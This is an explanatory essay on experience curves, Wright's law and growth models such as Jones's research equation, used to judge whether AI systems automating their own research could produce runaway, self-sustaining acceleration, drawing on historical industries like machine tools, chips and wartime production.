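# Experience curves and automated AI research: what industries that helped build themselves imply for runaway feedback

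## The experience curve and the claim about AI research

An experience curve, or Wright's law, describes how the unit cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the total number ever made) doubles. Aeroplanes, ships, machine tools and computer chips have all followed such curves. In a few industries, the product was also used to make or improve products of the same kind. Lathes cut parts for other lathes, and engineers design the next chips with software that runs on computers. This is a feedback loop, in which a technology's output is used to make or improve that technology.

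AI systems now do part of the work of building AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff were running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the codebase. People at both companies still choose the research goals. If the human share of the work keeps shrinking, progress could run away, with each AI system building a better one sooner than the last did. The machine tool, semiconductor and industrial robot industries began using their own products to help make new ones decades ago, and there are records of what followed.

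### Wright's law

T. P. Wright was director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright when he published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" in 1936. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, dates the start of Wright's studies to 1922. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, finds the article's idea in military procurement at least a decade earlier, and adds that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve.

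Wright plotted the cost of each aeroplane, or one component of that cost, against its sequence number. The curve dropped steeply and then flattened. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, it became a straight line. Wright had little data by later standards. Mishina points out in *Learning by New Experiences* that one of Wright's series stopped short of 150 aircraft and another short of 40.

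A straight line on logarithmic axes corresponds to the formula

C(x) = a · x^(−b)

where x is cumulative production, C(x) is the cost of the x-th unit, a is the cost of the first unit and b measures how steeply cost falls. (Wright himself used the average labour per aircraft over all aircraft built so far. J. R. Crawford, working with data from the Second World War, applied the rule to each single unit, as the formula here does. Once production is large the two versions have nearly the same slope.)

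The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling. Dividing the cost at 2x units by the cost at x units cancels both a and x and leaves 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b) at any starting point. A learning rate of 20 percent means 2^(−b) = 0.8, which gives b ≈ 0.32. Aircraft planners met this case so often that it had two nicknames, the "Eighty Per Cent Curve", after the cost that remains, and the "Minus One-third Curve", after the approximate exponent. Both appear in RAND's *An Airframe Production Function*.

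Here is the 20 percent curve for a product whose first unit costs $1,000:

| Doublings | Cumulative units | Cost of the latest unit | Saving from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1,000 | – |
| 1 | 2 | $800 | $200 |
| 2 | 4 | $640 | $160 |
| 3 | 8 | $512 | $128 |
| 4 | 16 | $410 | $102 |
| 5 | 32 | $328 | $82 |
| 10 | 1,024 | $107 | $27 |

The first doubling took one extra unit and saved $200, while the tenth took 512 extra units and saved $27. If a factory's yearly output is constant, its costs fall more and more slowly, because each doubling of cumulative production takes twice as long as the one before. Cost falls by a steady percentage per year only if production keeps growing by a steady percentage per year. Progress accelerates only if something outside the curve makes production, or whatever else counts as experience, grow at a rising rate.

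Learning rates also differ widely between products. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which most published estimates lie between 5 and 40 percent. After ten doublings, a 5 percent rate leaves 60 percent of the original cost and a 40 percent rate leaves 0.6 percent. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have a rate near zero. Coal, for example, has not become steadily cheaper to produce, even though a great deal of it has been mined.

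Boeing's B-17 bomber programme, which Mishina studied at the Seattle plant, is a good real case because it was short and well documented. The first five aircraft of the mass-produced version, delivered in September 1941, took 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316. Fitting the formula to the monthly data gives b = 0.472, a learning rate of 27.9 percent, though Mishina shows that this standard fit has statistical problems, so the decimal place is not reliable. Hours per aircraft fell by 89 percent, but the price the government paid fell by only 40 percent, from $242,200 to $144,824, partly because the bomber was improving and partly because labour was only one component of the cost. The amount of one input needed can therefore fall much faster than the cost of the whole product. This matters for AI because the most impressive figures there concern particular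 inputs such as code.

There were early doubts about the straight line too. Colasuonno reports that Wright's total-cost curve changed slope at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units, and that a later Boeing study predicted that the curve would eventually level off. The economist Armen Alchian found no point in his wartime data where costs stopped falling, but could not rule one out at larger volumes. There is a separate dispute over whether costs fall because of practice on the shop floor, the passage of time, or research that would have happened anyway, and the answer matters to anyone extrapolating the curve.

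### Good's argument and its modern form

A B-17 does not help to build the next B-17. The claim about AI concerns a product that would.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its classic form. Good considered a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Good also thought the threshold was close to ordinary human ability. If engineers could build a machine with an ordinary intellect, he judged it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

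He offered no support for that last estimate, though the argument needs one like it. Suppose that the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, the successor manages a 5 percent improvement, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but the line never gets more than about 21 percent beyond where it began. An explosion therefore does not "unquestionably" follow unless improvements stay large enough and arrive quickly enough. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs into a bottleneck, meaning an input that automation does not supply and that limits output however plentiful the other inputs become.

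The modern argument requires only a machine that can do the work of AI researchers, not one that beats every human at everything. A large part of that work raises algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. In an example from Anthropic's November 2026 presentation to investors, transcribed by Willison (2026), a model takes 100 units of computing power to train. A fourfold "compute multiplier" lets the company train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would otherwise have needed 400. Multipliers combine with one another. The company expects Claude eventually to discover them "entirely by itself", so that their number grows "faster and faster".

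Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more and better research, and that research yields better algorithms. This story benefits a company selling shares, though people at Anthropic also tell it as a warning. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes co-founder Jack Clark on a near future in which each version of Claude could be built by its predecessor "without human involvement". In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark puts the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent.

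Unlike Good's version, this one is about measurable quantities. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a fall in unit cost, which is what Wright plotted, and it amounts to a halving roughly every nine months. Human researchers did most of the work behind it, and how the pace will change when they no longer do is an open question.

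### Feedback, full automation and self-sustaining acceleration

People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for at least three different things, which causes much of the confusion in this debate. In May 2026 *Behind the Curtain* applied it to AI that helps speed up AI research. A month later, when AI already met that definition, *When AI builds itself* reserved the phrase for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and added that "we are not there yet".

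Feedback is the weakest of the three ideas, because it requires only that a technology contribute to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues observe that almost any technology in human history would qualify. A smith can use a hammer to make a better hammer, but nobody expects runaway improvement in hammers as a result.

The automated share is the fraction of the work or cost of producing or improving a technology that the technology itself supplies. Under full automation, the technology does all the work of improving itself. Short of that, the share can be high for one task and tiny for another. OpenAI's agents now write a great deal of research code, but high-level planning remains a minimal part of their output. More than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Companies also automate less than AI could,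 since regulation or slow adoption may keep people in jobs that a machine could do.

"Runaway" here means self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising even if outside inputs such as human labour do not grow. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage, so the doubling time stays the same. It can be slow, as with money earning 3 percent interest, although people often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". When growth is faster than exponential, the doubling time shrinks.

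Suppose that AI capability, on some agreed scale, doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and that each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit within 24 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical extreme, in which capability reaches infinity in finite time; a real system would hit some physical limit first. Now suppose instead that the doublings take 12 months, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on, each being 12 divided by its place in the sequence. Growth still speeds up forever, but capability never reaches infinity at any date. The two sequences are identical for the first 18 months, so an observer during that period could see the acceleration but couldn't tell which sequence was under way.

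Acceleration alone is also not enough to show that progress is self-sustaining. *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before, so growth over the period was faster than exponential. But outside inputs were also growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Such rapid growth in people and chips might speed up the field even without help from its own products.

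None of these three conditions guarantees the next. Feedback can exist for centuries with a small automated share. Growth can still slow down after full automation if each discovery makes the next much harder or if computing power runs short. The growth rate could also, in principle, start to rise on its own before automation is complete, if the partly automated loop is strong enough. In a rough calculation for 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put the loop below that point. They estimate that a one-unit gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, has been raising research productivity by around 9 percent, while self-sustaining acceleration would need at least 15 percent. They think the 9 percent figure is rising.

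### Why machine tools, chips and robots

A useful historical test needs an industry with good records and a feedback loop, in which the industry's products help make more of the same products. Aircraft manufacturing has good records but no such loop. Machine tools and semiconductors have both, and Mishina lists them among the industries where the experience curve fits the data well. Lathes and milling machines make parts for other lathes and milling machines, and industrial robots help assemble other robots. Semiconductors are the closest to AI research because computers help design chips as well as produce them.

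If feedback alone were enough for runaway growth, growth rates in at least one of these industries should have risen for a long time without the industry adding ever more engineers and capital. The initial evidence is against this. Cunningham and colleagues, citing work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, say that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

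One reading is that feedback loops normally behave this way, so automated AI research should bring fast but limited gains. The other is that the loops in those industries were too incomplete to be good evidence about AI research. People still designed each new lathe, but AI agents may soon take over the design of their successors. Choosing between these readings requires knowing how much of the work was automated in each industry and how progress changed as that share grew.

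## What makes costs fall: production experience, time or research

Suppose a factory uses robots to build robots, and the cost of a robot falls by 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles. At least two explanations fit this experience curve. One is that the manufacturer learns to build robots more cheaply by building them. In that case the feedback loop speeds up learning, because the robots increase output, and the added experience makes the next robots cheaper, so the factory can build even more. Another is that other industries keep supplying better motors and batteries. In that case the extra output adds no learning, and costs would have fallen just as fast if the factory had built half as many robots.

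Governments face the same problem when they decide whether to subsidise a new technology. In *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Geanakoplos quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 complaint that projecting trends over time is "basically a confession of ignorance" and that such trends "are not policy variables". A government can increase production by ordering more aeroplanes, but it can't speed up a trend that depends only on time.

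Research complicates the question because it can result from production or happen without it. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, describe work on a large chemicals producer where cost tracked production most closely for products with their own research projects on the manufacturing process. Research that saves a dollar per unit is worth more to a firm that expects to make a million units than to one that expects to make a thousand. Production may therefore lower costs mainly by making research worth paying for. But Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also cite evidence of large improvements in technologies that nobody was yet selling, which production experience can hardly explain.

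### Sahal's identity

In 1979 Sahal showed that an experience curve can appear even if production has no effect on cost at all. Suppose that cumulative production x grows at a constant rate g per year, starting from x₀:

x(t) = x₀ · e^(gt)

Suppose also that cost falls at a constant rate m per year, starting from C₀, for reasons that have nothing to do with production:

C(t) = C₀ · e^(−mt)

The first equation gives the time at which production reaches any level x, namely t = ln(x/x₀)/g. Putting that into the second equation removes time altogether:

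C = C₀ · (x/x₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with the exponent b = m/g. It appears here because cost and production changed over the same years, even though the derivation includes no effect of production on cost.

Here is a product whose cumulative production doubles every three years and whose cost halves every nine years because of outside progress:

| Year | Cumulative units | Cost per unit |
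|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100 |
| 3 | 2,000 | $79 |
| 6 | 4,000 | $63 |
| 9 | 8,000 | $50 |

Cost falls by 21 percent with each doubling of production, almost exactly matching the classic aircraft curve. If production had grown more slowly and taken all nine years to double once, outside progress would still have halved the cost. The learning rate would then come out at 50 percent, so the industry would appear to learn faster even though it had produced less.

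*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) lists the growth rates of cost and cumulative production for 51 technologies. For solar panels, cost fell at a rate of 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.318. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.38, which matches the exponent from fitting Wright's law directly and means a learning rate of 23 percent. The fitted exponents imply learning rates of about 44 percent for transistors and 83 percent for milk. Yet transistor costs fell by roughly 39 percent a year, while milk production improved by only 2 percent a year on the performance measure used in place of cost. Milk's learning rate is so high because its cumulative production grew by less than 1 percent a year, a pace at which doubling takes about a century. That slow growth is partly a result of how the researchers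 estimated the milk produced before their data begin.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked the identity on 62 technologies and found that m/g matched the fitted exponent closely. In almost every case, cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially. Because cumulative production is a running total, it smooths out the booms and slumps that could otherwise help show whether costs respond to production or to time. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues derive an approximation for this smoothing. If production grows by an average of 10 percent a year, the variance of yearly growth in cumulative production is about a twentieth of the variance of yearly growth in production.

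### Nordhaus's criticism of estimated learning rates

The economist William Nordhaus argued in 2014 that if experience and outside progress both lower costs, the usual estimates overstate the effect of experience for two reasons. They include cost reductions that came from outside progress, and they don't account for customers buying more when prices fall, which makes some of the growth in production a result of falling costs rather than a cause.

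Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer restate his model, which is short enough to work through. Let k be the yearly rate at which cost falls and G the yearly growth of production, which under steady growth is also the growth of cumulative production. Cost falls through outside progress at rate h and through experience with the true exponent b, so k = h + bG. Production grows because demand rises by itself at rate d and because cheaper products sell better, so G = d + εk. Here ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in sales that follows a one percent fall in price. Solving the two equations and dividing k by G gives the exponent that an analyst would find in the data:

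fitted exponent = (h + bd) / (d + εh)

With outside progress of 2 percent a year, demand growth of 8 percent, an elasticity of 1 and a true exponent of 0.2, cost falls by 4.5 percent a year and production grows by 12.5 percent. The fitted exponent is then 0.36, which implies a learning rate of 22 percent, although the true rate is 13 percent. If experience had no effect (b = 0), the analyst would still report a learning rate of 13 percent. The fitted exponent equals the true one only if outside progress is zero.

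Adding a time trend to the statistical fit, to account for outside progress, works poorly when experience grows at a constant percentage rate. The logarithm of experience then rises in a straight line over time, as the trend does, so their effects are hard to separate. When Nordhaus added a trend, some estimated exponents changed by more than a factor of ten. Separating experience from outside progress requires an industry whose production grew very unevenly, for reasons unrelated to cost.

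### Military production in the Second World War

American war production between 1940 and 1945 comes close. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold from 1940 to 1942. Price was one of the criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but it was not among the three announced in March 1942, which were speed of delivery, saving the best facilities for the hardest items, and choosing firms that needed little new machinery. Orders depended on the needs of the war, so output of many products rose quickly, levelled off and then fell. Ford's M-20 armoured car went into production in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per car fell throughout, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of output.

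Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three sets of data. The first has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series covering aircraft, ships and motor vehicles, including 23 from Ford's archives. The second has an early and a late unit cost for 523 products, taken largely from a formerly secret handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third consists of ten price indices for the War Department and its branches. In their main analysis they related changes in cost to changes in cumulative production and to a time trend common to all products in the set. (They left the Quartermaster branch out of the price analysis because its prices rose. It bought ordinary goods such as clothing, which factories had already been making in large numbers before the war.)

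| Data | Learning rate after allowing for time | Share of cost decline from experience | Share from the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 14% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 4% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 46% | 54% |

Experience and time therefore mattered about equally overall. The version published two years later, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps that conclusion. A conventional fit to the labour data, with no time trend, gives the familiar 20 percent learning rate, so in these data the usual method exaggerates the effect of experience, as Nordhaus said. But the exaggeration is modest, and for most individual products adding a trend barely changed the estimate. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer think that Nordhaus's estimates were unstable because production in his data grew too steadily.

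The labour evidence is the strongest of the three, and it also gives experience the largest share. The contract price evidence is weaker. With a time trend included, the estimated effect of experience just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect disappears when each branch has its own trend, although the margin of error is then too wide to rule out the original figure. The equal split also depends on the researchers' estimates of how much of each product firms had made before the war. Under plausible alternative estimates, the time trend's share could reach about 70 percent.

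The time trend also reflects more than the passage of time. In the labour data it is about 2.2 percent a month, far more than would be expected in peacetime. New machinery probably explains some of it. Military research was also growing fast, but there were no monthly figures for research on each product, so its effect could be included in either column of the table. Most of these products also had fixed designs, which makes the war a poor guide to technologies that improve through successive designs.

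Even so, the result puts a rough limit on what a feedback loop through production can do. Suppose costs fall by 10 percent a year, half of it from experience. If a technology helps to make itself and doubles the growth rate of its cumulative production, the half from experience doubles and the other half stays the same. Costs then fall by about 15 percent a year, compared with 20 percent if the whole decline came from experience.

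### Forecasts, learning rates and rising costs

Nagy and colleagues compared Wright's law with several rival formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data available at some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with "Moore's law", in the broad sense of any cost that falls exponentially with time, close behind. If experience were the real cause of falling costs, one might expect Wright's law to forecast them much better than a time trend does. A formula by Nordhaus that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

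Lafond, Bailey and colleagues found a similarly narrow gap, even though their Wright's law forecasts used the true figures for later production, which no real forecaster would have. Sahal's identity explains why this large advantage helped so little. As long as production grows steadily, the two laws make nearly the same prediction, so a good forecast from either one is no evidence about what makes costs fall.

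Both laws also leave wide margins of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk, a series that drifts downwards but takes a random step each year. In the simplest version, a forecast τ years ahead based on m years of data has an expected squared error of

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

where K measures the typical size of the random steps. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. For solar panels K is about 0.15. With five years of data, a typical error is a factor of about 2.3 after ten years and 4.6 after twenty. With forty years of data, the twenty-year error shrinks to a factor of 2.3. Young technologies, for which people most want forecasts, have the shortest records.

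Solar power may soon provide a better test. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so installation has to slow down before then. Solar electricity should reach about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if cost depends on time, or $12 to $15 if it depends on cumulative production. They consider it an open question which forecasting method is best. Nagy and colleagues lean towards Wright's law over long periods, because information technologies have at times improved faster than exponentially, which a constant time trend cannot produce.

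Learning rates also vary widely in the data of Nagy and colleagues. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) summarises these data by the number of times production must double to halve the cost. The range is 1 to 10 doublings for chemicals (equivalent to learning rates of 7 to 50 percent), 1 to 2.5 for hardware (24 to 50 percent) and 2 to 10 for energy (7 to 29 percent).

Costs can also rise with experience. Nuclear reactors have become more expensive in much of the world as companies built more of them, though Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, point to South Korea as evidence that a country can learn to build them more cheaply. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, found that the cost of building coal plants in the United States fell from 1902 to 1970 and then rose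 until 1990, partly because of pollution controls. A forecast made in 1970 by extrapolating the earlier decline would have missed this rise.

Cheaper coal plants could not have lowered the price of electricity indefinitely, because their operators still have to buy coal. Wind power has a similar limit. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper each year, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up a growing share of the total, so the learning rate for the whole wind farm falls even if turbine makers learn as fast as ever.

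### Production and research effort

Forethought, a research organisation, uses its table to estimate how quickly robots that build robots could become cheaper. The table's heading refers to doublings of production, but three of the rows come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measured something else. Those rows give 3 doublings for the whole economy, 0.2 for Moore's law (here in the original sense, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and 2 to 10 for agriculture.

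Bloom and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, the improvement each one achieves. Their calculation does not include factory output. Their figures are values of β, the number of times research effort must double, for each doubling of the technology's performance, to keep progress from slowing. The higher β is, the faster returns to research diminish as the technology advances.

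The chip figure in Forethought's table, 0.2, is easy to check. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which is a little over four doublings. Density doubled about every two years over roughly four decades, or about 20 times. Dividing four by 20 gives 0.2 doublings of researchers per doubling of density. If the figure described production instead, costs would halve whenever cumulative production rose by 15 percent, a learning rate of 97 percent. The transistor data from Lafond, Bailey and colleagues imply that halving costs takes about 1.2 doublings of production, roughly six times as many.

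The difference matters because feedback loops can multiply either production or research effort. Robots that build robots increase production, but they increase research effort only if someone spends the proceeds on research or the robots do research themselves. Forethought therefore cannot use the figure of 3 for the whole economy to say how many times the number of robots must double before their cost halves. AI systems that do AI research increase research effort directly, even if manufacturing does not grow. β is the relevant number for these systems, and a learning rate taken from factory output is a poor substitute.

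## When a technology that helps make itself accelerates

Growth from a feedback loop accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the one before. That depends on how much extra production or research a doubling makes possible, and on how the difficulty or cost of the next doubling changes. The next doubling often gets cheaper in a production loop, because costs fall with experience, but it usually gets harder in a research loop, because researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first.

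### Machines that build machines

Imagine a factory whose machines can build copies of themselves with no other inputs. Let K be the number of machines, and suppose they never wear out, so that K also equals cumulative production. Each machine supplies a fixed amount of machine time per year. The owner spends a constant share s of that time on building new machines and sells the rest. If a new machine takes an amount c of machine time to build, the stock grows at the rate

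dK/dt = s · K / c

If c is constant, growth is exponential, because twice as many machines build twice as many new ones. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) argues that robots that can build robots start exactly at the threshold of acceleration, and that any improvement in robot technology takes them past it.

Wright's law provides that improvement. The cost c now falls in proportion to K^(−b), so the equation becomes

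dK/dt = k · K^(1+b)

where k combines the constants. Dividing by K gives a growth rate of k · K^b, which rises as the stock grows whenever b is above zero.

At a learning rate of 20 percent, each doubling of the stock makes new machines 20 percent cheaper, so the next doubling takes only 80 percent as long. If the first doubling takes 5 years, the next ones take 4 years, 3.2, 2.6 and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25 years. For any learning rate, the total is the first doubling time divided by the learning rate. At 5 percent it would be 100 years, so slower learning delays the runaway but doesn't prevent it.

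The economist Robert Solow found the same property in models of whole economies. Some growth theorists had assumed that 10 percent more capital, which could include skills and knowledge as well as machines, always yields 10 percent more output. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), Solow considered a slightly higher return, with output proportional to K^1.05, where K is capital. Increasing capital by 20 percent then raises output by a little over 21 percent instead of 20, a difference that might be too small to detect in real data. Yet a country that invests a tenth of its output would reach infinite output in about 200 years. In the factory, an exponent of 1.05 corresponds to a learning rate of only 3.4 percent.

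Solow did not expect this to happen to Germany or France ("They should live so long"). He used the calculation to show that a tiny error in the theorists' assumption changes the whole prediction, which is also a reason to be suspicious of the factory model.

No real stock of machines becomes infinite, but Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a model predicting this can still accurately describe a long stretch of growth before some limit makes it fail. The practical question is how many doublings happen before then.

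### The ceiling set by costs that never fall

Real machines also need inputs such as ore, land and skilled labour, and some of these may not get cheaper with experience. Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, give a formula for a product of this kind. If a fraction α of the initial cost C₀ follows Wright's law and the rest never changes, then

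C(x) = C₀ · [(1 − α) + α · (x/x₀)^(−b)]

where x₀ is cumulative production at the start. As x grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the cost never falls below (1 − α) · C₀.

Suppose that 30 percent of the factory's initial cost is for inputs of this kind, which the owner buys at a constant price by selling machine time. The cost of a machine can then fall no lower than 30 percent of its starting level. Since the growth rate is inversely proportional to cost, it can rise to at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times its starting value. The table compares this factory with one in which every cost falls. In both, the learning rate is 20 percent on the costs that fall.

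| Doublings of the stock | Growth rate if every cost falls (start = 1) | Growth rate if 30% of the initial cost is fixed | Fixed inputs' share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 35% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 57% |
| 10 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 80% |
| 20 | 87 | 3.2 | 97% |

The two factories would be hard to tell apart after one doubling, but after ten, one would be growing more than three times as fast as the other. The slower factory would by then be spending most of its money on inputs that originally made up less than a third of its costs. It would still be growing exponentially, and faster than at the start, but its growth rate would have almost stopped rising.

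Electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, show the same shift in costs as wind farms. Ouassou and colleagues describe an analysis by Böhm and co-authors of one type of electrolysis cell. The cell's bipolar plates have a learning rate of 18 percent and initially make up 51 percent of its cost. Their share falls to 24 percent once manufacturers have made 1,000 times as many cells.

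The ceiling of 3.3 still assumes that the owner can buy as much of the fixed-price inputs as the factory needs. Suppose each machine needs 100 hours of work from a skilled fitter, and only 50 fitters exist, each working 2,000 hours a year. The factory can then build at most 1,000 machines a year. That is 10 percent growth for a stock of 10,000 machines but only 1 percent for a stock of 100,000, so the growth rate falls towards zero however cheap everything else becomes. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the same reasoning to whole economies, where growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

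### Why industries have not run away

In this model, an industry that made all its own inputs and kept learning would eventually run away. No industry has done so, which means that at least one assumption is wrong for real industries. There are several candidates:

- The machines may have done only part of the work, with people and bought-in materials supplying the rest. The loop then has a ceiling, or stalls when one of those inputs runs short.
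- Costs may have fallen mainly because of outside progress. In the wartime data, experience accounted for roughly half of the decline. If its true effect were zero, the loop alone could produce only steady exponential growth.
- Learning may fade, as the later Boeing study predicted for aircraft. The growth rate then levels off even with no fixed inputs.
- Owners may not keep reinvesting the same share of output. If machines multiply faster than the demand for what they make, each one earns less, and building more stops being worthwhile.
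- Machines wear out. Wear does not stop a loop that starts out growing well above the rate of wear, but a weaker one can shrink away before it has gained enough experience to grow.
- There may not have been enough time. If the first doubling takes 40 years, a learning rate of 20 percent puts the runaway 200 years away.

Full automation would remove the first of these obstacles, but fading learning or weak demand could still hold back a feedback loop. Records of output and cost alone can't show which explanation is right, because several of them would produce similar curves.

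### Jones's equation for research

AI systems can also improve AI without anyone making more machines, by finding better algorithms. Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · E^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, E is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. It is usually 1 or less, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 percent. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research. Ord uses economists' nicknames for these effects, "stepping on toes" for duplication and coordination and "fishing out" for diminishing returns.

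Dividing the equation by A gives the technology's growth rate:

growth rate = δ · E^λ · A^(−β)

With a constant number of researchers, this falls as the technology improves. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time A doubles. To keep it steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so research effort must double β/λ times for each doubling of the technology. Turning that ratio upside down gives the returns to research:

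r = λ/β

The value of r is how many times the technology doubles when research effort doubles. When effort grows at a steady percentage rate, cumulative and current effort double equally often, so either can be used. The estimates of β in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" in effect set λ to 1, so a β of 0.2 for computer chips gives an r of 5, and a β of 3 for the whole economy gives an r of about a third. The research organisation Epoch AI repeated the calculation for the United States economy and got an even lower r, about 0.25.

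The economy kept growing despite such a low r because societies kept adding researchers.

### When AI supplies the research effort

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies Jones's equation to fully automated AI research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how much research work a given amount of computing power can do. Doubling A then has the same effect as hiring twice as many AI researchers. If the total computing power c stays fixed, research effort is

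E = c · A

and the growth rate becomes

growth rate = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. The table shows four cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

| λ | β | r | First four doubling times (months) | Time for endless doublings |
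|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 41 months |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 12, 10.1, 8.5, 7.1 | 75 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | no finite limit |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | no finite limit |

In the last case, AI does all the research, yet progress slows down. Full automation might still make the first doubling much faster than human researchers could, and a company might well describe that as an explosion. The first two cases have the same r but take very different amounts of time, because r determines only whether progress accelerates. The speed depends on λ − β and on how long the first doubling takes.

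Ord also uses r, but for the exponent of A in the final equation for dA/dt, which is 1 + λ − β. Ord's r would be 1.5 instead of 2 in the first case above, and −1 instead of 1/3 with the whole economy's figures. Both versions cross 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise an estimate of one can't be used for the other.

The simplest version of this loop predates Jones's equation. Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. When speeds double, the AI researchers also think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, speed becomes infinite after four. In Jones's terms, Solomonoff set λ to 1 and β to zero, so ideas never get harder to find. Ord objects that each doubling of computing speeds has required growing amounts of labour and capital.

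Epoch AI's version assumes that research needs only thinking, but AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. If better software doesn't reduce that need, the model overstates the case for a runaway. However, A measures only how efficiently the AI researchers run. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and sees it as something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Ord also shows that if generation time cannot fall below some minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential but cannot reach infinity in finite time.

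There is a historical precedent for a loop that supplied its own researchers. For most of history, better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas, some of them about farming. If the number of people a society can feed is proportional to its technology, then E = c · A holds with people in place of AI. Forethought gives rough figures for the world's population:

| Year | Population | Years to the next doubling |
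|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 million | 1,100 |
| 1100 | 400 million | 660 |
| 1760 | 800 million | 140 |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 60 |
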